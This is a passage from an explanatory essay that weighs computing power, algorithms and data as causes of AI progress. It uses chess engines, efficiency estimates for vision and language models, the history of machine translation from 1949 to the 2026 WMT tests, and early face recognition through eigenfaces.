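Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, combined 30 processors with 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer hippke, estimates how much computing power a better program would have needed to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a much later chess program, could examine. The program reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), about the speed of an ordinary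 1994 PC processor (70 MIPS). This was a simulation, and it gave the program more memory than a 1994 PC might have had.

A year later, hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the opposite combination by running Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern processor. Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games to Stockfish 13 and drew the other 18, which implies a gap of 941 Elo points. Together, the two experiments roughly cover all four combinations of old and new software and hardware.

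| Elo rating | PC from 1994 | Modern machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 2,850 | 3,630 |

The total gain is 1,215 points. If Rebel moves to the modern machine before Stockfish replaces it, hardware adds 274 points, or 23% of the gain, the share hippke reports. If Stockfish replaces Rebel on the old PC first, hardware then adds 780 points, or 64%. The average of the two shares is 43%. These percentages are rough, because the ratings come from different lists and the figure for the old PC is for an earlier version of Stockfish. But the order of the steps changes hardware's share by far more than any plausible error in the ratings. Another study, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, held clock speed fixed and found that hardware was about twice as important as software. All these shares are well below the nine-tenths that the regression on chess ratings attributed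 to computing power.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for the contest that prompted hippke's second experiment. He wanted to distinguish software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because its designers adapted it to faster machines. This requires measuring how many times less computing power the new program needs to match the old one at its usual speed, and how many times more the old program needs to match the new one. If the second ratio is much larger than the first, much of the progress was adaptation.

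For two versions of Stockfish eight years apart, hippke found ratios of about 30 and 32. Adaptation therefore seems to have mattered little over that period, although the first figure rests on only ten games. In those eight years, processors of similar price became eight times as fast, which is three doublings, while improvements to the program were worth about five doublings.

Christiano also noted that a new chess program running on an old computer still benefits from later computing power, because developers improve such programs by having them play very large numbers of games on modern computers. A 1994 PC might have been able to run Stockfish, but people in 1994 might not have been able to develop it.

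### Image and language models

For neural networks, researchers usually compare training compute. The 2012 network AlexNet set the standard for accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that by 2019 a network could match it with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

The estimated rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed depends on the score used for comparison. Early methods could reach an easy score with only a little more compute than later ones, so the saving appears small. But they might never reach a very hard score, however much compute they used, so the saving appears unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that choosing an easier or harder score can change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten.

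"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" fitted one formula to the published results of many image models, with separate terms for compute, data and the year. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. It also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement from AlexNet to a large, much later model, and attributed 44% to algorithms, 44% to compute and 12% to data.

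*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years this would amount to a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it supplied 58% of the doublings in effective compute. The Shapley values give physical compute a larger share, attributing 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

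The 22,000-fold figure extends a trend to a comparison that no one made, between an early method and a recent one at the same high performance. Nobody has observed a gain that large, or even a 10,000-fold gain, between any two models in the data. We also cannot tell from the data whether newer models learn more from each text or just learn from better texts. And because methods and budgets improved together, their effects are hard to separate, as in the regression on chess ratings.

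### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual inventions. They took a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a predicted efficiency 21.7 times that of an LSTM, the older design, but the modern Transformer measured only 7.9 times as efficient.

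They then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested. Designs that use only part of the model for each token may reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 2, better data by up to 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens by about 1.6. Combined with the tested improvements, these came to a factor of only about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. When the researchers trained both designs at many sizes, the avoidable loss fell as

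**A · C^(−0.093)** for the Transformer and **B · C^(−0.067)** for the LSTM,

where C is training compute and A and B are constants. The LSTM improves more slowly, so to match a Transformer trained with compute C it needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Dividing by C shows that the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations, it grows by a factor of about 200, although neither design has changed.

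By contrast, a Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

A second change that matters more at large scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. According to a rule published in 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. According to a 2022 correction, both should grow tenfold. For small models the two rules give similar results, but the gap widens as compute grows. The table gives the estimated gains at 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

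| Change | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the gain, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

These estimates extend the fitted curves far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. If the difference between the two exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Developers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, and similar effort might have made large LSTMs better than the curves suggest. The conclusion that a few changes supplied most of the gain is more reliable than the estimate of the total, because it held throughout the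 range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Earlier experiments with speech models also showed that Transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency about 20-fold for a developer with a training budget of only 10¹⁶ operations. Hardware that doubles in performance every two years improves 32-fold in a decade, so without the growth in training budgets, algorithmic progress would have looked slower than Moore's law. Much of what is counted as algorithmic efficiency in the accounting identity would not have existed without more physical compute, and the extra compute would have achieved far less without the Transformer.

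### From two to sixty times a year

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given result is falling differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because researchers hold different results fixed. The eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* means that the compute needed falls almost threefold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training and is based on how well a model predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2.1-fold fall a year for developers whose budgets grow with the field's. Mertens and colleagues found shared progress that works out at about 2.3-fold a year, which leaves out improvements that individual developers kept to themselves.

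Two analyses from December 2025 give higher rates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues put scores from many tests on one scale and estimated a rate of about sixfold a year. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for models catching up to a level of capability that others have already reached.

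Post-training raises test scores as well as pre-training, and this alone could explain much of the difference. If better post-training lets a model reach the same score with a tenth of the pre-training compute within one year, as Epoch AI estimated for reasoning models, a threefold yearly reduction in compute becomes thirtyfold for that year. The rate would then return to threefold unless a similar improvement followed. A developer who is catching up can also train on a stronger model's answers, and the count leaves out the compute used to create that model.

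The high rates are therefore relevant to how quickly the computing power needed for an ability falls after someone has demonstrated it. They are a poor guide to when a new ability will appear, because no stronger model exists yet to learn from. Even the lower estimates may be too high. According to an analysis cited by Gundlach and colleagues, developers with more compute also tend to use more efficient methods, and correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

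The price users pay to run a model reflects the combined effect of algorithms, hardware and competition. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the price of a given level of performance on tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms responsible for about threefold. At those rates, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. That decline is fast enough to make expensive tasks routine, provided models can already do them.

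### Methods that suit the machines

Some methods are useless until computers are fast enough. One example is Monte Carlo tree search, which made Go programs much stronger starting in 2006. To judge a move, the basic version plays many games from it to the end with mostly random moves and counts the wins. It then explores the more successful moves further. It needs almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

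A win rate estimated from n random games has a typical error of about 0.5/√n. After 100 games the error is 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good move from one that wins slightly less often. After 10,000 games the error is half a point, and the program can detect differences of one or two points. A programmer who tried the method on a machine 100 times too slow would have seen poor play and might reasonably have dropped the idea.

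Later Go programs rely on neural networks, which makes it even harder to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Old programs cannot reach that level even on large clusters of computers. This is an enormous algorithmic gain by the usual measure, which counts the operations used during play but not those used in training. The commenter nevertheless credited hardware, because the network's strength comes from training that was impractical on earlier machines.

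Hardware also influences which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. The Transformer had such an advantage over the LSTM. It can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs, whereas an LSTM must process them in order.

Linear programming shows how a new kind of chip can change the preferred method. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. The tables of numbers in planning problems consist mostly of zeros, which solvers skip, while GPUs work best on full tables. Researchers have since developed solvers, such as *cuPDLPx* (2025), that use different methods suited to GPUs. A method can use more operations and still finish sooner if the chip can perform many of them at once, so a count of operations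 would not explain the switch.

A small experiment shows which methods would have worked on old machines. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and in 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it. He kept the network at its original size but trained it with modern techniques, including a different measure of error, a better rule for adjusting the parameters and protection against memorising the examples. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that this removed 60% of the errors, and according to Erdil and Besiroglu, the improvement needed no extra data or compute.

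LeCun's group could therefore have had a much better digit reader in 1989 if they had known these techniques. They lacked knowledge, as McCarthy would have said, although finding such techniques usually means training many networks to see which changes help. Karpathy tried a miniature version of the Transformer for images that used the same compute as the original network, but it performed poorly. A researcher who compared the two designs on 1989 machines would have been right to reject the Transformer.

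## Machine translation from 1949 to now

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a way to translate text. By then people had been trying to make computers translate for almost seventy years, and the idea of treating translation as a statistical problem was nearly as old as the electronic computer. The history therefore shows how long a lack of computing power can hold back an idea, and whether faster machines alone would have been enough.

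### An idea before its machines

In July 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, circulated a memorandum that proposed using computers to translate. He compared a Russian article to an English one written in code, and hoped that the statistical methods of wartime code-breaking would apply. For words with several meanings, he suggested that a program look at the neighbouring words. Researchers could measure how many neighbours the program needs to settle the meaning in most cases.

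Nobody at the time could count the necessary word sequences. Brown and Mercer (2013) recall in *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred* that ENIAC, then the best-known computer, held twenty ten-digit numbers and performed about 350 multiplications a second. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows a billion different three-word sequences. Hardly any text was machine-readable, either.

Researchers turned instead to dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, argued that such programs would never match a good human translator. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. Readers know that a box does not fit inside a writing pen, so the pen must be a playpen. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a computer all the knowledge of this kind that translation needs,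 so he thought the obstacle was the lack of a method.

The US government asked a committee of scientists, known as ALPAC, whether its spending on machine translation was worthwhile. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that it saw no prospect of a useful system soon. American funding for the field collapsed. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, points out that the report was about economics and did not judge whether machine translation was scientifically possible.

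Computing was only part of the cost of the machine translation that ALPAC assessed, so the limits of the computers of its day probably don't fully explain its judgment of feasibility. People also had to type in the Russian text and correct the English output, and a faster computer would have done neither job. A company called SYSTRAN kept improving a rule-based system after 1966 and found customers who would accept rough translations at a low price. Its system used very little computing power by later standards, because people supplied the dictionaries and rules.

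### Translation as a calculation

In the late 1980s a speech recognition group at IBM returned to Weaver's idea. Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and their colleagues submitted a paper to COLING, a conference on computational linguistics, in 1988. An anonymous referee wrote that people had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science". The conference accepted the paper anyway.

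Twenty-five years later, Brown rearranged the referee's words, saying that given the machines of 1950, it would have been more reasonable to write that "the force of crude computers is not science". The early failure had shown only that the computers were too small, but the field had taken it as evidence that the method was wrong.

IBM's method starts from a French sentence f and looks for the English sentence e that is most probable given f. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

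**P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f).**

P(f) is the same for every candidate translation, so the program can ignore it and look for the e that maximizes P(e) × P(f | e). This means calculating the probability of the French given the English, even though the program is translating from French into English. The advantage is that P(e), which measures how likely a sentence is as English, can be estimated from English text alone. P(f | e) can then be fairly crude about grammar, because P(e) is low for candidates that no English speaker would write.

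A language model supplies P(e). IBM's version predicted each word from the two before it. To estimate the probability that "is" follows "the house", the program counted how often "the house is" occurred in its English text and divided by the count for "the house". Multiplying the probabilities for every word in the sentence gives P(e).

The translation model supplies P(f | e). It assumes that each French word comes from some word in the English sentence, and the list of these links is called an alignment. At the start, the program has neither the links nor the word probabilities. If somebody had marked the links in thousands of translated sentences, it could count how often "house" produces "maison", and if it already knew these probabilities, it could work out the likely links.

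The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm resolves this circularity by starting with a guess and improving it repeatedly. Suppose the only data are two translated phrases, "the house" for "la maison" and "the flower" for "la fleur". At first the program treats all three French words as equally likely translations of any English word.

In the first round, it therefore divides each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "The" gets half a count for "la" from each pair, for a total of 1, and half a count each for "maison" and "fleur". Dividing these counts by their sum, 2, gives "la" a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. "House" gets half a count each for "la" and "maison", so each has a probability of 50%.

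In the second round, "house" is twice as likely as "the" to produce "maison", so it receives two-thirds of that word instead of half. This leaves less of "maison" for "the", whose probability of producing "la" rises to 60%. That gives "the" a larger share of "la" in the third round.

| Rounds completed | "the" produces "la" | "house" produces "maison" | "house" produces "la" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
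| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 69% | 64% | 36% |
| 10 | 98% | 90% | 10% |

The program matched the words in two phrases without a dictionary. On real text, the same procedure matched "starred" with the French phrase "marquées d'un astérisque", an example Mitchell takes from IBM's papers in *Whether Something Works*. IBM's simplest model used only word probabilities like those in the table. Later models also estimated how many French words each English word produces and how far words move within the sentence.

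The last step is the search for the best English sentence. If a program tries five translations for each of ten French words, in every possible order, it has about 35 trillion candidates (5¹⁰ × 10!). Checking them all at a million a second would take more than a year. IBM's program instead built sentences piece by piece and dropped unpromising ones early.

### What held the IBM group back

Even with this shortcut, Brown and Mercer needed ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence on their workstations. Wilks says it took an hour. IBM's managers considered the project a luxury, and it survived on a contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

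The group was also short of text. For its earlier work on speech, it wanted ordinary English with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, so it hired typists to copy out children's books. After about a million words, the vocabulary was still too large. The group found what it needed in a million and a half words of laser patents. Later it obtained 60 million words from a publisher of books for the blind, and about 100 million words of legal testimony that IBM had paid hundreds of keypunch operators to enter during an antitrust case. Brown worked for the government for a time in return for a copy of the Federal Register, its official journal. An oil company would hand over only a sorted list of eleven-word snippets, which the researchers reassembled into the original documents.

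Translation needed the same text in two languages, which was rarer. The Canadian parliament publishes its debates, known as Hansard, in English and French, and a colleague at IBM learned from a stranger on a plane that the record existed in computer-readable form. Asked in 2013 why the group had moved from speech to translation, Mercer answered, "Probably because of the Hansards data." By his account, the data determined when the work started.

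In tests that DARPA supervised, IBM's system still did significantly worse than SYSTRAN, which used hand-written rules, on French texts that were new to both systems. The quality of IBM's translations also varied more from text to text. Wilks reports that pure statistics produced acceptable translations of around 40% of sentences. IBM had taken about four years to get this far, and SYSTRAN's French system had reached a similar level after three or four years.

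IBM then improved its system by adding linguistic knowledge, including a table of 12,000 French verbs and rules for rearranging questions. Wilks saw this as a concession that statistics alone could improve translation only so far. He also doubted that the method would spread, because few languages had anything like Hansard. Brown and Mercer don't remember the additions as a change of principle. They say they had never opposed linguistics but had not known any.

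Computing power could at least be expected to get cheaper. Mercer puts the fall in its price at 35 to 40% a year, for decades. To translate the sentence in one second instead of ten minutes, a user needs 600 times as much computing for the same money. At a fall of 35% a year, the computing that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1/0.65 each year, so the wait is

**ln 600 / ln(1/0.65) ≈ 15 years.**

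At 40% growth a year, the wait is 12½ years, and at the middle of Mercer's range it is about 14. Counting 14 years from 1990, IBM's method should have become fast enough for everyday use in about 2004. Google opened a statistical translation service to the public in 2006. If Wilks's figure of an hour is right, the wait is 16 to 19 years, and the forecast becomes 2006 to 2009.

The agreement is good, but the calculation covers only speed. IBM's program would have produced the same translations on a machine 600 times as fast, and most of them would still have been unacceptable. To get better translations, researchers had to use the extra computing power for something other than running the same program faster.

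### Two trillion words

Researchers used much of the added computing power to count more text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes how Google built language models from up to 2 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times as much text as IBM's collection of legal testimony. These models were still tables of counts, with up to 300 billion different sequences of up to five words. In 1994 Wilks had called even four-word sequences "computationally prohibitive".

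Most valid five-word sequences never occur in any collection of text, so a simple count would give them a probability of zero. The best known remedy, Kneser-Ney smoothing, takes some probability from the sequences that did occur and gives it to those that didn't. Brants and colleagues tried a much cruder method. If a five-word sequence has never occurred, their program drops the first word, looks up the remaining four and multiplies the result by 0.4. It repeats this with shorter sequences if necessary.

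The researchers named the method Stupid Backoff. Its scores are not proper probabilities, because they don't add up to 1, but a program that only compares candidates doesn't need them to. On small collections of text, Kneser-Ney gave better translations. As the text grew, Stupid Backoff came close to it, because fewer sequences were missing and the treatment of missing ones mattered less. Stupid Backoff also took far less computation to train. Training on the largest collection took about a day on 1,500 computers, and the researchers did not train a Kneser-Ney model of that size.

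Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* describes this pattern, in which a simple method that can use more computation catches up with a refined one. Philip Resnik, who had worked with the IBM group as a student, said at the 2013 meeting that it was depressing to spend a year on an interesting idea and then find that doubling the text helped more.

The returns were still small. Researchers score translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. In Google's experiments, each doubling of the news and translated text added roughly 0.4 to 0.7 of a point, and each doubling of general web pages added only about 0.15. At half a point per doubling, gaining ten points takes about a million times as much text, and at 0.15, gaining even one point takes about a hundred times as much.

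Text and computing power would have been little use without each other. At Mercer's rates, a dollar bought between 1,500 and 5,900 times as much computing in 2007 as in 1990. If Google had spent the same money on machines in 1990, its one-day job would have taken between 4 and 16 years. But nobody in 1990 had 2 trillion words to process, because most of Google's text came from the web.

### From counting to learning

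No realistic growth in computing power would have improved the counting method much. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, each additional word in a sequence multiplies the number of possible sequences by 1,000, or about ten doublings. Most of these sequences never occur, which keeps the table manageable but also means that most long sequences remain uncounted even with more text. Brown and Mercer said in 2013 that a brute-force model of twenty-word sequences would still not work very well, even with billions of documents.

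Wilks had made the same point. He wrote that generating whole novels would be trivial if a program could use sequences of 75,000 words, but that sequences of more than three words were not practical. He was right about tables of counts, but language models now use a different method to take account of texts longer than 75,000 words.

A neural translation model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Training on a sentence about dogs therefore helps the model translate one about hounds, whereas a table of counts treats the two words as unrelated. The model predicts each word of the translation from the whole source sentence and the words already produced, so the exact sequence doesn't need to have appeared in the training data.

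In 1997, two research groups in Spain built small neural translators whose designs resemble those of two decades later. They could handle only tiny vocabularies, and the idea was almost unused until 2014. That year, a Google group trained a large LSTM to translate, using eight GPUs for about ten days. In 2016, Google began to replace its statistical service with a neural one. Training one model took 96 GPUs about six days. Google reported that human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average.

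The wait between 1997 and 2014 is good evidence for Moravec's side. The smaller version of the 2017 Transformer took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. A personal computer of 1997 performed roughly 100 million instructions a second and would have needed about a thousand years to train it. Someone who had the complete design in 1997 could not have tested it on ordinary equipment or found out by experiment which details mattered.

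Yet the Transformer itself was an improvement in method. Google's 2016 system had scored 24.6 BLEU points on a standard English-German test. The smaller Transformer, trained on the same public collection of translated sentences, scored 27.3 with a seventh of the training computation. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a similar saving between small models of the two designs.

Neural methods depended even more on large collections of text than statistical methods did. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles showed this in 2017 by training English-Spanish systems on collections of different sizes. With 400,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU points and the statistical one 16.4. The neural system overtook the statistical one only at about 15 million words. Later researchers got better results from small collections by adjusting the training. But in 2017, a developer with only 400,000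 words would have been better off with the statistical method, even with the best computers available.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose large language models (LLMs) have now overtaken dedicated translation systems. Researchers compare systems each year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The 2024 results appeared in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". According to *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 won the most comparisons by human judges in 2025, and Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below LLMs on every task.

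For widely used languages, the best systems have come so close to human translators that comparing the two has become difficult. The subtitle of *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) refers to "the Era of Human-Level Systems", and the subtitle of *REBEAL* (2026) is "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice". Many automatic measures, or metrics, use human translations called references as their standard, so faults in the references can distort a comparison. *REBEAL* ranked nine systems with clean references and again with faulty ones. Five of seven kinds of fault hardly changed the order, but when the references contained swapped names, two of the metrics reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems.

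*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking of the 2026 entries in which two kinds of "human" translation ranked far apart. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, while machine translations that people had corrected averaged 1.3, ahead of every system. People could evidently still improve the machine's work. But the ranking program may simply score the style of machine translation higher, and its developers say that only human judgments can settle this.

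Translation tests have had to become harder. *North Small Translate* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, describes the expanded 2024 test as mostly solved by the best systems and the 2026 test as significantly more difficult. According to WMT (2025), general translation is nearly human in quality for languages with plenty of text, but using terms correctly and consistently in science, finance and law is still far from solved.

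The most detailed recent figures come from a developer's tests of its own model. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compares the team's new translation model with its predecessor and competitors. Two AI models scored each translation from 0 to 100.

| System | English and about 30 widely used languages | English and 64 languages with less text | Mandarin and five languages of China |
|---|---|---|---|
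| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemma4-31B | 93.2 | 85.8 | 50.7 |
| Hy-MT2 (previous model) | 92.1 | 67.8 | 79.5 |
| Hy-MT3 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, with reasoning | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |

The five languages in the last column are Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese. The systems score about the same on widely used languages but very differently on these. Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3 both have 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, so they need about the same computation to produce a word. The gain of 25 points on languages with less text came from changes in training, after the team extended the model from 38 languages to 102. Hy-MT2 had done badly on those languages because its developers had not prepared it for them.

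Small differences in the table mean little. One of the two AI judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also competed and got the highest average when allowed to reason, so its scores deserve some suspicion. Human judges also disagree with each other. When ten professional annotators scored the same translations, their scores for a single translation typically differed from the average by about 16 points.

On 5,000 real-world samples, the AI judges found at least one mistranslation in 32% of Hy-MT3's outputs, down from 56% for Hy-MT2. They gave 41% a perfect score and called 2% poor. So most of these translations are good enough to act on, but someone who needs every sentence to be right still has to check. Extra computation during translation helps. Gemma4-31B's average across the general tests rose from 76 to 85 when it reasoned before answering, although reasoning typically takes several times as much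 computation, or more than ten times as much. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an Amsterdam team's entry that spends the extra computation on producing many candidate translations and having AI judges choose among them.

Some languages have so little text that developers still turn to other methods. WMT added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi in 2026 (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Tencent left these three out of its evaluation. The conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists an entry for Northern Sámi that combines dictionaries with translation rules, much as researchers did before 1966. Another team gave a language model explicit linguistic knowledge.

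### What computing power, text and method contributed

A rule-based program running on a 1970s computer could produce translations that some customers would pay for. The systems that made translation routine needed far more computing power, because both the counting done in 2007 and the training done in 2017 would have taken years or centuries on the machines of a decade or two earlier. Critics underestimated Weaver's idea partly because they had seen it only on machines that could hold a few numbers.

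McCarthy's test, which asks whether a slow machine could do the work once if given enough time, gives a mixed result. Hy-MT3 needs less than a trillion operations for a typical sample. A 1 MIPS workstation, like those Moravec describes from the late 1980s, would take up to twelve days, if it had enough memory for 30 billion parameters. One chip of the kind in Colossus can in principle process more than a thousand such samples a second. With a great deal of extra storage, a researcher in 1990 might have run an already trained modern translator on a very few sentences, but nobody could have trained one.

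Moravec's stronger claim, that people already knew brute-force solutions and lacked only the machines, is wrong for translation. Weaver proposed an approach but gave no procedure. IBM later developed one, but it improves so slowly with more text that computing power alone could not have brought it to present quality. Researchers had to replace its tables of counts with models that generalise from one sentence to another. They could have managed without the Transformer for some time by using several times as much computation, since LSTMs already translated well in 2016.

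Text was just as necessary, but it did not have to consist of translated sentence pairs. In 2018 researchers trained neural systems on separate collections of text in each language. These systems translated much worse than those trained on pairs, but they showed that more computation and a better method can partly replace a source of translated text like Hansard. The only substitute so far for text in the language itself is people who write its dictionaries and rules by hand.

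The dates also had different causes. IBM began when it did because it found the Canadian debates. Statistical translation reached the public at about the time that Mercer's price trend implies, when the web was also supplying the text. Researchers revived neural translation seventeen years after its first small trials. A shortage of computing power most likely caused the delay, since the revival came soon after researchers learned to train large networks on GPUs.

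## Face recognition from 1964 to now

Neural networks replaced older methods of face recognition in the mid-2010s, at about the same time as in translation. But a shortage of computing power explains much less of the early history of face recognition than of translation, because the first face recognition system needed very little computing power.

### Measurements by hand

From 1964 to 1966, the mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe and two colleagues in Palo Alto worked on finding a photographed person in a large collection of portraits. An intelligence agency paid for the work, so they published little of it. Bledsoe had earlier addressed *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (1963) to a research group that was a front for the CIA. According to History of Information's *Woodrow Bledsoe Originates Automated Facial Recognition*, an operator marked points such as the pupils and the corners of the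 eyes on an electronic tablet. The computer then calculated 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, and returned the stored faces with the most similar distances.

Bledsoe wrote that the problem was hard because of the "great variability in head rotation and tilt, lighting intensity and angle, facial expression, aging". Two pictures of the same person with the head turned differently have little in common point by point, so he expected any direct comparison of images to fail. His program estimated how the head was turned and converted the distances to what they would be in a frontal view. This required the three-dimensional shape of the head, so he used a standard head based on measurements of seven real ones.

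Comparing one set of 20 distances with 2,000 others takes roughly 120,000 operations, or about a second on a machine that performs 100,000 a second. The operators who marked the pictures were far slower, at about 40 pictures an hour. At that rate, marking 2,000 pictures takes 50 hours, and marking the roughly 12 million in recent tests would take one person about 150 years of full-time work.

A group at the Stanford Research Institute continued the project and found that the computer consistently beat people on a collection of over 2,000 photographs. In one comparison, the fastest of three people needed six hours to match 100 faces, and the computer took about three minutes. But a person first had to mark points on each face by hand, and at 40 pictures an hour, marking two pictures of each face would take another five hours. People also coped better than the computer with turned heads and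 poor photographs. A faster computer would not have removed the need for marking by hand, because the researchers had no procedure for finding the points automatically.

In 1973 Takeo Kanade built the first system to perform every step automatically. His program used a general model of a face to decide where to look for each feature, measured the features and compared the results with those of known people. In *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (1991), Turk and Pentland still counted it among the few fully automatic systems. They considered feature-based methods fragile and hard to extend to several views of the head.

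### Eigenfaces

Turk and Pentland's program treats an image of 256 by 256 points as a list of 65,536 brightness values instead of measuring individual features. It subtracts the average training face from each training image and finds the patterns that account for most of the remaining differences. These patterns look like ghostly faces, and Turk and Pentland called them eigenfaces. Any face is roughly the average face plus some amount of each eigenface, so those few amounts can represent the face.

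The obvious way to find the patterns is to calculate how every image point varies with every other. This produces a covariance matrix with 65,536 rows and columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. The eigenfaces are its eigenvectors, which are lists of values that the matrix multiplies by a constant. Finding them all takes at least about 65,536³ operations, or nine years on a 1 MIPS computer.

A little algebra avoids nearly all of this work. Suppose that there are 16 training faces. Subtract the average from each and put them side by side as the columns of a table A, with 65,536 rows and 16 columns. Apart from a constant factor, the covariance matrix is AAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The product in the other order, AᵀA, has only 16 rows and columns. If v is an eigenvector of this small matrix, then

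**AᵀA v = μ v,**

where μ is a constant. Multiplying both sides by A gives

**AAᵀ (Av) = μ (Av),**

so Av is an eigenvector of the large matrix. The shortcut misses nothing useful, because 16 faces can differ from their average in at most 15 independent ways.

Building the small matrix takes about 17 million multiplications, or 17 seconds at 1 MIPS, and solving it takes almost no time. This is about 17 million times less work than the full calculation. Computers would need 24 doublings in speed to match that saving, which would take nearly half a century under Moore's law. As with checkers, the size of the gain depends on the baseline, and the full calculation was not the only alternative to the shortcut. MIT Media Lab's *History of Face Recognition* credits Kirby and Sirovich with the shortcut, but adds that Teuvo Kohonen had already approximated such patterns with a simple neural network.

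Turk and Pentland tested the method on 2,500 images of 16 people. The program learned from one image of each person and used seven eigenfaces. It named the right person in 96% of images when the lighting changed, 85% when the head's orientation changed and 64% when the head's size in the picture changed. To eliminate wrong names, they had to let the program reject 19%, 39% and 60% of the images, respectively, as unknown.

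Recognition with eigenfaces took 0.4 seconds on a Sun 4 workstation, and a faster machine would not have corrected its mistakes. Eigenfaces capture whatever varies most between pictures, even if it is unrelated to identity. *Face Recognition* (2006), an overview by a US government committee on biometrics, notes that the method typically needs a full frontal view, with the eyes and mouth lined up.

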